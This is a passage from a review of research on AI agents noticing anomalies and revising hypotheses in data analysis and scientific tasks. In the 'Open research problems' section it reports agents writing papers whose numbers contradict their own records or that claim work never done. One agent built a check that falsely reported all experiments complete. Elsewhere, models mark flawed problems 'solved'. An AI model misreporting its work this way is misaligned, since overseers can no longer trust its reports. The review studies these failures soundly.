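A model could have calculated all of the precomputed statistics from the table, so the 26-point improvement is good evidence that models often failed because they had not run a suitable analysis. The wording of the questions mattered for the same reason. With Python alone, models correctly answered 51.0% of the feature questions when they were written in statistical language and 32.8% when the same questions were written in everyday business language, which doesn't specify the calculation. The precomputed statistics narrowed this gap to about 6 points.

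### Time series and text

A time series is a sequence of measurements at regular intervals, such as a website's visitors per minute. In *Can LLMs Understand Time Series Anomalies?*, Zhou and Yu (2025) tested six hypotheses about how language models find unusual stretches in a time series. They generated series with four types of anomaly: isolated odd points, values outside the normal range, changes in frequency and changes in trend.

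| Hypothesis | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning doesn't help | Ask for reasoning or for a direct answer | Held: reasoning lowered scores |
| Models find periodic patterns through their habit of repeating text | Add slight noise, so that the numbers no longer repeat exactly | Rejected: scores fell about equally for text and images |
| Models follow trends by doing arithmetic | Show wrong sums, which cut accuracy at addition to 12% | Rejected: anomaly scores barely changed |
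| Models find anomalies more easily in images than in text | Give the same series as a plot and as numbers | Mostly held, except for frequency changes in the two commercial models |
| Models share the limits of human vision | Use trend changes too subtle for people to see | Rejected: scores were similar to those on ordinary trend changes |
| Models do worse on longer inputs | Shorten the series from 1,000 steps to 300 | Held: shorter series gave better scores |

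These results are a poor guide to current systems. The four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, are long outdated, and developers have since trained models to reason before answering. Zhou and Yu also compared the best few of 21 prompts in each condition, which can make small differences look more systematic than they are. The arithmetic result is probably the least useful today, because an agent can do its calculations in code.

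Kang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Time Series Anomalies Like an Expert*, built a system called SAGE around numerical tools. Four copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 each look for one family of anomalies, such as isolated points or disrupted cycles. Another copy weighs their findings and decides which intervals to report. The main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged time points that are anomalous) and recall (the share of anomalous points that the system flags):

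$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Kang and colleagues compared SAGE with eight conventional detectors and four other systems based on language models. SAGE and those four systems all ran on Sonnet 4.6. The table gives F1 as a percentage for SAGE, the best conventional detector, the best of the four other language-model systems, and Isolation Forest, a common statistical method.

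| Detector | Web traffic (Yahoo) | Infrastructure (KPI) | Web services (WSD) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 79.7 | 61.0 | 58.1 | 66.3 |
| LSTM-VAE, a neural network | 51.8 | 42.2 | 44.2 | 46.1 |
| LLMAD, a language-model system | 76.8 | 19.5 | 41.6 | 46.0 |
| Isolation Forest | 51.4 | 39.9 | 33.1 | 41.5 |

SAGE's lead depends heavily on its tools. When Kang and colleagues removed them, its score on the Yahoo data fell to 34.8, well below Isolation Forest's. The main comparison also left out a simple method that subtracts the trend and the regular cycle from a series and flags what remains. This method scored 53.2 on average, better than all eight conventional detectors. Kang and colleagues did not feed SAGE's tool outputs to an ordinary program, so it isn't clear how much the language model added.

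The system was also better at finding some anomalies than at identifying their type. In 32 artificial series with a distorted or shifted pattern, the copy responsible for patterns found evidence in the right place 97% of the time. But when it did, the system's most confident label matched the type of anomaly that had been planted only 31% of the time.

A language model can also help without judging the data at all. Attia El Hili, Tiomoko and Ancourt (2026), in *LLM-Generated Feature Pools for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, cut each series into short windows and calculated a few statistics for each one. They then scored a window by how far its statistics lay from the median:

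$$\text{score} = \frac{|\text{value} - \text{median}|}{\text{median distance from the median}}$$

If five windows have average levels of 10, 11, 9, 10 and 30, the median is 10 and the median distance from it is 1, so the last window scores 20 and the others score 0 or 1. A detector that measured only the spread within each window could miss this jump.

With ten handwritten statistics, the method scored 0.529 on 350 series, where 1 is perfect. The best neural network that hadn't been pretrained on other series scored 0.45. Attia El Hili and colleagues then showed language models example plots from each subject area, without naming the area, and asked for ten more statistics. For data on human activity, one model identified jumps in level and proposed several measures of level, which the handwritten list lacked. Choosing from both lists raised the overall score to 0.588, about equal to the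 best pretrained detector. As in SleuthBench, the choice of what to calculate limited what the system could find. But here the language models were good at suggesting calculations, perhaps because they had been shown labelled examples of what to look for.

Finding anomalies in text takes a different skill, because the model must notice that a sentence contradicts or doesn't fit the rest of a passage. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (Yoa, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tests this with seven types of problem, including contradictions, ambiguous pronouns and breaks in tone. One model wrote the problems and a second checked them. The first then made them harder until a third model failed or the attempts ran out. The best of 12 models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 60%. All 12 are now outdated, and the scores are low partly because the procedure searches for problems that a model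 gets wrong. In six of the seven types, an anomaly is always present, so the model doesn't have to decide whether a passage is normal.

### Explaining rare tool failures

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (Mao, 2026) studied whether models explain a tool failure differently as failures become rarer. Three small open models repeatedly called a tool that failed at one of eight rates, from one call in five to one in 10,000. Mao expected explanations to grow longer as failures became more surprising, then to shrink sharply once failures were so rare that the model treated them as noise.

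Mao compared five conditions, in which the model was asked for explanations immediately after each failure, at the end of a batch, after a delay, with a reminder of the preceding run of successes, or not at all. Explanation length showed the predicted rise only when the model had to explain each failure immediately. In this condition, explanations averaged 28.4 words at a failure rate of 5% and settled at 17 to 19 words at the three lowest rates, so the predicted collapse didn't appear even in this condition.

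This result is very weak evidence. Mao found the rise by splitting the data after the combined results had shown none, and one of five groups can easily show a rise by chance. A regression on 210 individual failures showed no sign of the predicted curve (p = 0.81) and explained less than 1% of the variation in length. Mao also ran 18 significance tests without correcting for multiple comparisons.

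No failures occurred in any of the 90 runs at the three lowest failure rates. At a rate of 0.1%, a run of 50 calls has a 95% chance of containing no failure (0.999<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.95). Mao therefore ran new sessions with one guaranteed failure each. Before the failure, the model saw a note describing a long run of successes, along with some ready-made examples of them. Any difference in results between common and rare failures could come from this change of method.

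The evidence more relevant to noticing comes from an even smaller sample, nine of the new sessions (three per model). In these, the model had to explain the result immediately without being told that the tool had failed. Llama 3.1 called the result unusual in two sessions and hedged in one, while Mistral hedged in all three. Qwen3 hedged once and twice treated the result as normal, although its own answers described the faulty checksum. When Mao told the models about the failure, all three called it unusual every time, but they no longer had to notice it themselves.

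### Detection rates and false alarms

Rarity also affects how far a user can trust a report of an anomaly, even if the model behaves the same way every time. Suppose a model screens 1,000 datasets, of which 10 contain an anomaly. It detects 80% of anomalies and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean datasets. It will then make 8 true reports and about 50 false ones (5% of 990), so only about one report in seven is true. In general, if *b* is the share of datasets with an anomaly, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate:

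$$P(\text{anomaly} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

| Case | True reports | False reports | Share of reports that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 anomalies, 80% detection, 5% false alarms | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| Same, but 100% detection | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| Same as the first, but 1% false alarms | 8 | 10 | 45% |
| Same as the first, but 500 anomalies | 400 | 25 | 94% |

Perfect detection barely raises the share of reports that are true, while cutting false alarms to 1% triples it. The last row resembles a benchmark in which half the cases contain an anomaly. A model could look reliable on such a benchmark even if most of its reports on ordinary data were wrong.

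A tool that raises 50 false alarms may still be worth using. If each report takes ten minutes to check, a researcher would find 8 anomalies in under ten hours, whereas checking every dataset would take a week of round-the-clock work. But false alarms also increase with the number of things a model examines. If it checks 20 columns in each dataset, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm on each, it will raise at least one in 64% of the clean datasets.

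A detection rate can also count a model's refusals to do the work as detections. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 mechanics problems with no valid solution and a solvable version of each. The open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 of the 30 impossible problems, an apparent detection rate of 33%. But it also rejected 14 of the solvable ones, and each time it mentioned only how hard the calculation was to do by hand.

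SleuthBench reports no false-alarm rate, and nearly all its questions presuppose a planted signal. The closest thing to a control is a question about whether a very small group provides enough evidence for a comparison, but its results are part of the data-quality average. Yoa and colleagues' text benchmark has the same limitation. The time-series scores do account for false alarms, because flagging normal points lowers precision. But precision also depends on how common anomalies are, so a detector's F1 would usually be lower on data with fewer of them.

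Control sets also need to be large. Several of the models Yang and Wang tested raised no false alarms on the 30 solvable problems, but a model with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 10% would have about a 1 in 20 chance of doing the same. In the example above, a rate of 10% would produce 99 false reports. *RPCBench* (2026), which tests whether models notice false assumptions in requests for recommendations, used a larger control of 400 pairs of clean and corrupted requests.

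### What being asked changes

Bluffbench2 gives prompted answers half credit, which reflects the difference between noticing a problem unprompted and noticing it when asked. Tests with flawed questions measure this difference more directly. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025), models seldom objected to a false premise on their own. When told to check for errors, GPT-4.1 found 73% of the errors and o4-mini found 74%. These models are old, but newer ones showed a similar weakness on RPCBench, where 11 models detected an average of 52% of the false assumptions without being asked. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, detected 60%.

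*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) tested models on images paired with requests that were ambiguous, contradictory or impossible, or that referred to something missing from the image. OpenAI's o3 handled 31% of cases correctly when the request didn't mention the problem, and 83% when it was asked about the problem in a yes-or-no question. Guessing inflates the second score, because a model can answer a yes-or-no question correctly by chance. If guesses are right half the time, o3 answered correctly without guessing in about two-thirds of cases, which is still about twice the first score.

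Yang and Wang's problems are the closest of these tests to data analysis, because some of the flaws are measurements that contradict a calculation. In one problem, a loaded beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down. The calculated movement of the left end is 3.49 mm upwards, but the problem gives a gauge reading of 2.84 mm downwards. Yang and Wang didn't warn the models that anything might be wrong, and they required each reply to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve".

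GPT-6 Astra reported the contradiction and answered "cannot solve". Claude Fable 5.1 also reported the contradiction, but calculated the answer without the gauge reading and marked the problem "solved". Claude Sonnet 5 wrote that the reading confirmed the end had stayed down. Claude Haiku 4.5 based its whole answer on the false reading.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 impossible problems without being warned, so some recent models hardly need a warning for flaws of this kind. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 out of 90. All 12 replies described the flaw, but in 11 of them the model solved a corrected problem and reported "solved". A program that read only the status would miss the flaw, and in 5 of the 11 replies the correction appeared only in the prose.

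Yang and Wang then changed the answer format for four models. They replaced the status "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason, but still didn't tell the models to check for flaws.

| Model | Impossible problems rejected | Solvable problems solved | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27 → 30 of 30 | 29 → 25 of 30 | 1 → 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12 → 30 of 30 | 28 → 30 of 30 | 0 → 0 |
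| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 → 30 of 30 | 24 → 19 of 30 | 0 → 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 → 15 of 16 | 11 → 7 of 16 | 0 → 2 |

The size of Opus 5's improvement is uncertain because it had rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the same problems in earlier runs with the original form, and Yang and Wang couldn't determine why it then rejected only 12. But the new form made a very large difference for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, which had done poorly from the start.

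The new form may have helped the models detect flaws as well as report them. In the first round, Opus 5 had described the flaw in every impossible problem it failed to reject, so it may only have needed a place to report it. Opus 4.8 had mentioned the flaw in only 8 of its 23 failures, but with the new form it rejected every impossible problem. The "flawed" option probably prompted it to check the question.

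Three of the four models also solved fewer of the solvable problems with the new form. Sonnet 5.5 had already been rejecting most of the impossible problems, so this loss cancelled the benefit, and the number of pairs in which it handled both versions correctly went from 26 to 25. Using one copy of a model to solve the problem and another to look for flaws might avoid the drop in solved problems, but Yang and Wang did not test that.

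## Studies of how AI agents reason through whole investigations

A benchmark question usually tests one part of an analysis. In a whole investigation, an agent has to choose what to measure, interpret dozens of results and decide when to stop. It can reason badly and still reach the right answer, so some researchers read agents' traces, the full records of their steps, tool outputs and written reasoning. A trace shows what the agent did when a result contradicted its hypothesis, but it can't establish evidence-grounded accuracy the way Zhang and Li's edited files can.

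### How researchers code a trace

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. In one run, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify an unknown compound, partly from its proton NMR spectrum. Each signal in such a spectrum comes from a group of hydrogen atoms. Its size gives the number of hydrogens in the group, and its number of lines is usually one more than the number of hydrogens on the neighbouring carbons.

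The agent guessed that the compound was an isopropyl ester. An isopropyl group has two identical methyl groups with three hydrogens each, so it should produce a signal for six hydrogens, as it did in the agent's simulation. The measured signal came from only three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but two messages later it submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, on the grounds that simulations are approximate.

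This was a poor explanation because, although a simulation may put a signal in slightly the wrong place, the number of hydrogens follows directly from the structure. The agent also cited as key evidence a signal with four lines, which suggests a hydrogen next to one methyl group. In an isopropyl group, that hydrogen sits between two methyl groups, so its signal has seven lines. The agent detected the anomaly and described it correctly but failed to revise its conclusion.

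To count such failures, Ríos-García and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in each trace.

| Label | Meaning | Example from the NMR run |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | A candidate explanation | The compound is an isopropyl ester |
| Test | An action that seeks information | Simulate the ester's spectrum |
| Evidence | The output of a tool | The simulated signal comes from six hydrogens |
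| Judgement | An interpretation of evidence | The measured signal comes from three, so this is the wrong compound |
| Update | A revision of a hypothesis | None |
| Commitment | Settling on an answer without full support | Submit the isopropyl ester |

In a second pass, Claude added links between the steps, such as "tests", "informs", "contradicts" and "updates to". A pattern is a particular arrangement of steps and links. For example, if evidence has no link to any later judgement or hypothesis, the agent has ignored it. The NMR run contains the pattern "contradiction without repair", because a judgement contradicts the hypothesis and no update follows. The researchers then calculated the share of traces that contained each pattern at least once.

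### What the agents did with evidence

Four of the eight domains mainly require an agent to carry out a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation or operating a microscope. A fifth involves planning how to synthesize a chemical. In the other three, the agent has to infer the structure of a compound, the ions in a solution or the layout of an electrical circuit. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports 619 coded traces.

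Agents ignored evidence in 68% of these traces, never updated a hypothesis in 71%, and revised one after contrary evidence in 26%. They made a claim without testing it in 53%, and used several independent tests on the same hypothesis in only 7%. The three models differed considerably.

| Share of traces in which the agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored at least one result | 81% | 77% | 35% |
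| Left at least one claim untested | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Never updated a hypothesis | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Left a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |

The 68% figure sounds worse than it is, because a trace counts toward it if the agent ignores even one result. Sonnet 4.5 performed best on the tasks and tended to make the most tool calls, so it had more results to overlook.

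Some of the ignored results were probably also unimportant. The coding instructions treat every tool output as evidence, which would include a message confirming that a file was saved. This may be why agents ignored evidence most often in the procedural domains (82% of traces) and least often in domains where they had to discover something (60%).

The coding could also exaggerate the problem. Claude read each trace in overlapping stretches of 20 messages, so it could miss a link between a result and its use much later, and it was told to leave out any link it was unsure about. A missing link can cause evidence that an agent used to be counted as ignored. Three experts who reviewed 25 traces agreed with 95.7% of Claude's labels and links, but they mainly checked the links it had drawn rather than looking for ones it had missed. The percentages are also uncertain because an appendix to the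 paper gives different figures, with Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o ignoring evidence in 88% of traces and revising a hypothesis after refutation in 4% and 1%.

At least one of the published examples is convincing. An agent looking for a compound with the formula C₁₈H₁₄O₂ obtained a list of 20 candidates, one of which was correct. It wrote that it was looking at the list, but then simulated the spectrum of a compound it had thought of itself, methyl 9-phenanthrenecarboxylate. That compound has the formula C₁₆H₁₂O₂, so it can't have been on the list.

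The 26% figure is a share of all traces, including those in which nothing contradicted the agent's hypothesis, so it is not the share of contradictions that led to a revision. N. M. Anoop Krishnan, one of the researchers, told Science News that even with clear contrary evidence an AI system "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan". This is too strong for Sonnet 4.5, which revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence in 41% of traces and left a contradiction unresolved in 23%.

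Ríos-García and colleagues report no comparable coding of human chemists, so nobody knows how far below human practice these figures are. People also hold on to refuted ideas, as some of Wason's students did. In 1982, Dan Shechtman observed a diffraction pattern with a symmetry that crystals supposedly could not have. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) suggest that a statistical model would probably have discarded the finding, but they also report that other scientists were hostile to it for several years.

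The models are also old. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other two from 2025, so the study doesn't cover the models of late 2026. It is good evidence that agents of that period sometimes recognised a contradiction and kept their answer anyway, but much weaker evidence that they usually ignored what they found.

### Continuing another agent's run

Ríos-García and colleagues also tested whether a good start would help. They chose tasks that agents solved between 20% and 80% of the time, replayed some steps from an earlier run, and let a new agent continue from there. In a task that involved training a machine-learning model, the first one or two steps of a successful run were enough to raise the success rate. In tasks that involved identifying compounds or ions or planning a synthesis, the success rate rose only if the new agent received all but the last one or two steps, by which point most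 of the work was done.

The late steps of failed runs are more informative about revision. Agents that inherited them succeeded at most 12% of the time in the two identification tasks, compared with at least 40% in the machine-learning task. An agent that readily questioned its own history would have recovered more often. But in the ion task, the failed run may also have used up part of a limited sample, leaving the new agent less to test.

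The researchers conclude that the reasoning failures persist even when agents receive nearly complete successful runs. However, they report only success rates for this experiment. Those rates rose when agents received such runs, but they don't establish whether the reasoning improved.

### Explanations that an agent's own data contradict

An agent can also get a correct result and explain it wrongly. *Position* (Eulig, 2026), a workshop paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, describes 28 runs of a physics simulation task in which agents had to distinguish muons from electrons using the arrival times of photons at a light detector buried in ice.

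A muon travels in a straight line and gives off light at a fixed angle, so the first photons arrive almost together. An electron sets off a shower of particles whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds. One measure that separates them is the share of early photons:

$$f_{\text{early}} = \frac{\text{photons arriving within 1 ns of the first}}{\text{all photons in the event}}$$

At a distance of 10 metres, it averages 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons.

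Eulig gave the agents four versions of the task. Five runs of each version used Claude Opus 4.6, and two used the older Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Instructions | Opus 4.6 found a reliable timing measure | Opus 4.6 gave a wrong explanation of a correct result | Gemini did the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research question only | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Question and a five-step procedure | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
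| Formula for the measure supplied | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Background with a false claim | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |

The three Opus agents in the first row measured the share of photons that arrived in the first 20–25% of each event's duration. At 10 metres, this share was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, and the agents concluded that light from electrons arrives in a sharper burst. The difference was actually caused by the number of photons. Electron events contained about eight times as many photons as muon events, so they were more likely to include one that arrived very late. A late photon makes the event longer, so the first quarter of the event is longer too and includes more of the other photons. For example, if nearly all the photons arrive within 10 nanoseconds but one arrives at 100, the first quarter lasts 25 nanoseconds and includes almost all of them.

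The agents' data contradicted their explanation, but to detect the conflict they would have had to calculate the share within a fixed time, and none did. In the other four cases, the contrary numbers were already in the agents' own tables.

In one of these cases, Eulig had told an Opus agent that electrons produce a larger share of early photons, which is false. The agent checked the claim and rejected it, as did the other four agents with the same instructions. It then chose a different measure, the spread of arrival times, and claimed that the muon's track alone produces a spread of 10–15 nanoseconds. It tested this claim less carefully than the one in its instructions. Its own table showed a spread of 6.73 nanoseconds for muons at 10 metres and 6.52 for electrons, so the measure barely separated them.

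In a less clear-cut case, a Gemini 2.5 Flash agent found that muons had the larger spread at 10 and 20 metres but the smaller one at 25. It reported the reversal, attributed it to scattered light and still called the spread a robust indicator. Eulig counts this as a failure, but when he combined the data from many runs, muons had the larger spread at 25 metres too. The reversal was noise, and abandoning the rule because of it would have been wrong. The agent's mistake was to give an untested explanation instead of running more simulations or saying that the result might be chance.

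The five-step procedure required agents to plan their plots, run the simulations, look for surprises, and write a section on what could be wrong before drawing conclusions. It eliminated wrong explanations from Opus 4.6, but partly because four of the five agents stopped using arrival times and instead used the number of photons or a combination of measures, without proposing a mechanism. Both Gemini agents gave wrong explanations even though they had challenged their own conclusions.

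Eulig proposes a check that relies less on self-criticism. A reviewer turns the agent's explanation into a prediction about conditions the agent did not use to support it, and tests it against the data for those conditions. This would have exposed four of the seven wrong explanations. To expose the other three, a reviewer would have had to calculate the correct measure, and so would already have to know which measure was correct. Eulig devised both checks after classifying the runs, so their success on these seven cases doesn't predict how well they would work on new ones.

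The study has enough runs to show that such failures occur, but too few to show how often. The classification also depends on one person's judgement. The abstract of *Position* on the conference website counts four wrong explanations among the eight Gemini runs. The full paper counts three and treats the fourth as an ordinary failure because that run's result did not hold up.

### Open research problems

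*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) reported a test of AI agents on problems that nobody had solved. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to published or recent papers and listed what a successful follow-up would have to include. Each of nine agents attempted all 15. The agents had no time limit, and the researchers restarted any that stopped early up to five times. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the requirements.

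One of the requirements was an integrity check. A paper failed it if, for example, its numbers contradicted the agent's own records. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the check.

| Agent | Papers that passed the integrity check | Papers with numbers that contradicted the records | Papers that claimed work the agent had not done |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 3 | 4 |
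| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 15 | 13 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 15 | 14 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 15 | 12 | 9 |
| Three open-weight models | 0 of 45 | 38 | 32 |

Opus 5.5 did much better than Opus 5, and GPT-6 Astra did better still. Astra's lead calls for some caution, because Astra also graded the papers. The scientists read some of the papers by Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and agreed with the grader every time on whether a paper had met its goal, but they read none by Opus 5.5 or Astra.

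Lee and colleagues also read the traces behind 64 of the papers. They found "lenient self-verification" in 58, meaning that the agent either accepted a result despite contrary evidence or treated a limited check as proof that the whole task was complete. The count combines both behaviors, so agents could have dismissed contrary evidence in far fewer than 58 papers.

Their main example is of the second kind. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of model at two settings, but its program for launching the experiments included only one setting. The agent then wrote a program to check that everything had run, but based it on the launch program's list instead of the original plan, so it reported 41 of 41 runs complete although four planned experiments had never started. Later reviews relied on the same check and repeated the mistake.

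In 34 traces, agents recognised that they had missed a requirement but did not go back to fix it. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, found that its new method beat the old one when trained on part of the data but did worse when trained on all of it. After the agent had tried many times to improve the method, it also did worse than the old one on three other materials. The agent acknowledged these results and based its paper on them. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure because the task set a target. However, the agent reported the evidence honestly, and a scientist who had run out of good ideas might have written the same paper.

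### Making agents record what they believe

One proposed remedy is to make agents write down their hypotheses and how strongly they believe each one. Takahara and Mizoguchi built a scaffold for this, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol (*Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, 2026). The agent enters each hypothesis it proposes in a permanent register, along with a probability. To change the probability, it must attach a piece of evidence and certify that the evidence is sound. It may declare a hypothesis supported at 0.8 or above and refuted at 0.2 or below, and must give a reason for shelving one in between.

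Takahara and Mizoguchi used the protocol to study which crystal structures a simulation program favours, and why. In one run, the agent assigned a probability of 0.50 to an explanation based on the electronic state of the atoms, which fell to 0.14 after the evidence came in. It then proposed a modified version at 0.58, which fell to 0.18. The register keeps this history in one place, whereas in an ordinary trace it would be scattered through pages of text.

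The agent estimates the probabilities itself, without a program to calculate them from the evidence. If it followed Bayes' rule, a hypothesis that started at 0.35 would reach the refutation threshold with evidence just over twice as likely if the hypothesis were false as if it were true. For a hypothesis that started at 0.81, the average for those the agent made by merging earlier ones, the evidence would have to be 17 times as likely. The agent never refuted a hypothesis that started above 0.7. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that it may have been right about all of these or may not have tested them hard enough.

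Takahara and Mizoguchi compared the protocol with an agent that made and revised plans, using GPT-5.5 for both. The planning agent spent 83% of its coded steps on tests and none on updating beliefs, while the agent with the protocol regularly moved from evidence to updates and verdicts. But the comparison was almost bound to favour the protocol, because the analysis counted each use of the protocol's tools as the corresponding step, and the planning agent had no such tools. The protocol clearly produced a better record, but we don't know whether it led to better conclusions, because Takahara and Mizoguchi did not compare the accuracy of the two agents' answers.

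There is better evidence of improved answers for EvoSCM, a scaffold that Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSCM*, tested on simulated problems in physics, materials science and biology. It represents each hypothesis as a structural causal model, which specifies which quantities affect which others and gives an equation for each effect. The agent keeps several competing models and repeats the following steps:

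1. It chooses an experiment for which the models predict different results.
2. It records every model's prediction before running the experiment.
3. It compares the predictions with the result and writes a rule describing what each model got wrong.
4. It edits the models accordingly and discards any that no longer fit the earlier data.

In one simulated world, the agent's early model had a force that weakened in proportion to distance. This model overestimated the force at intermediate distances, so the agent added a factor that made it weaken faster. A later edit corrected the remaining errors at very short distances and produced the true law.

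On 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics, EvoSCM raised GPT-5.5's single-attempt success rate from 7% to 56%. On a task about how genes regulate one another, GPT-5.6 Luna recovered the whole network 77% of the time with EvoSCM and 19% without it. Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered.

| Version, with GPT-5.5 on the physics worlds | Average score for explaining the physics |
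|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 51.6% |
| Full EvoSCM | 75.1% |
| Hypotheses written as ordinary text | 48.2% |
| Experiments chosen at random | 47.5% |
| Only one model at a time | 63.3% |
| Models rewritten freely, without the editing rules | 70.7% |

With hypotheses written in ordinary text, the system did no better than the ordinary agent, even with the rest of its parts in place. The gain depended on a hypothesis precise enough to yield a numerical prediction, and on an experiment that could prove it wrong. The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol also stores its hypotheses as text, although it calls for a testable prediction with each one.

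These tasks suit EvoSCM well because each simulated world follows definite laws that its model can express. Real data may also contain errors, and EvoSCM can only edit its model, so it has no direct way to conclude that a measurement is faulty. If somebody had swapped two columns in a file, EvoSCM might build an elaborate explanation of the resulting data as if they were correct.

### Whether scaffolds matter

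Ríos-García and colleagues argue that better scaffolds can't fix the failures they found. In their statistical analysis, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the choice of scaffold for 1.5%. Bisht and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, add the argument that a scaffold in which agents criticise and rank ideas only selects from what the model would have produced anyway.

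The 1.5% depends on which scaffolds and models the researchers compared. They used two simple scaffolds, which differed mainly in how the model wrote its tool calls, and three models of very different ability. If they had compared three similar models and two very different scaffolds, the percentages might have been reversed. They acknowledge that they did not test more elaborate scaffolds.

The EvoSCM results show that adding a scaffold can help more than switching to a newer model. On the physics worlds, replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 raised the ordinary agent's score from 39.8% to 51.6%, while adding EvoSCM to GPT-5.4 raised it to 65.3%. EvoSCM also avoids the objection about selecting from the model's existing ideas, because it chooses more informative experiments and so gives the model evidence it would not otherwise have had. Bisht and colleagues themselves recommend giving agents a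 lasting, revisable record of their beliefs, which is roughly what EvoSCM and the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol provide.

A scaffold helps only if the model can use it. When Takahara and Mizoguchi ran their protocol with the much older GPT-4.1, the agent in one of three runs proposed three hypotheses and carried out computations but never attached any results to the hypotheses.

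## Systems designed to search for surprising results

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built AutoDiscovery with the University of Massachusetts Amherst. AutoDiscovery records an agent's beliefs in order to find surprises, whereas EvoSCM and the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol record them so that the agent will revise them properly. The user supplies a dataset but no question. The system then proposes hypotheses, tests them, and spends more effort on lines of inquiry that have already produced surprising results.

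### How AutoDiscovery measures surprise

Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, describe a loop in which copies of a language model play different roles:

1. One copy proposes an analysis, and another states a hypothesis that predicts its outcome.
2. The software asks the model 30 separate times whether the hypothesis is true, without showing it any results.
3. Other copies write the code, run it, interpret the output and check that the analysis followed the plan.
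4. The software asks the same question 30 more times, now with the results in the prompt.

The model's answers vary because it chooses its words partly at random, and the system treats the share of "true" answers as the strength of its belief. It represents each belief as a beta distribution, a curve over the possible values of θ, the probability that the data support the hypothesis. If the model answers "true" *k* times out of *n* before seeing the results and *m* times out of *n* afterwards, the two distributions are:

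$$\text{prior} = \mathrm{Beta}(1+k,\; 1+n-k)$$

$$\text{posterior} = \mathrm{Beta}(1+k+m,\; 1+(n-k)+(n-m))$$

The mean of Beta(*a*, *b*) is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is zero if they are identical and grows as the posterior favours values that the prior made unlikely:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \int_0^1 p_{\text{post}}(\theta)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{post}}(\theta)}{p_{\text{prior}}(\theta)}\,d\theta$$

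Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the method with the hypothesis that the femininity of a hurricane's name predicts the property damage it causes. Suppose the model answers "true" 6 times before the analysis and 27 times after it:

| | "True" answers | Distribution | Mean belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the results | 6 of 30 | Beta(7, 25) | 0.22 |
| After the results | 27 of 30 | Beta(34, 28) | 0.55 |

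The Bayesian surprise is about 7.6. Although 90% of the later answers were "true", the mean rises only to 0.55 because the formula gives both sets of answers equal weight.

Agarwal and colleagues combine the answers this way because the model on its own discards its prior too easily. GPT-4o's initial belief that health strongly predicts lifespan was 0.96. After it read 25 facts for the claim and 25 against, its answers averaged 0.51, whereas the formula gives 0.74. The formula is a compromise, since by Bayes' rule evenly balanced evidence should leave the belief near 0.96.

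A result counts as a surprise only if the mean belief reaches or crosses 0.5. In the original system the reward was either 1 or 0, so the size of the Bayesian surprise did not affect the search. The hurricane result counted as a surprise, but with 23 "true" answers instead of 27 the mean would have stopped at 0.48 and the reward would have been 0. A shift from 14 "true" answers to 17, which moves the mean only from 0.47 to 0.52, would have received a reward of 1. In February 2026 the team switched to a graded reward based on the change in the mean. They also replaced the true-or-false question with five options, from "definitely false" to "definitely true".

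### The tree search

Each hypothesis is a node in a tree, and new hypotheses branch off from earlier ones, whose results the model can read. The system decides where to branch next by giving each node a score:

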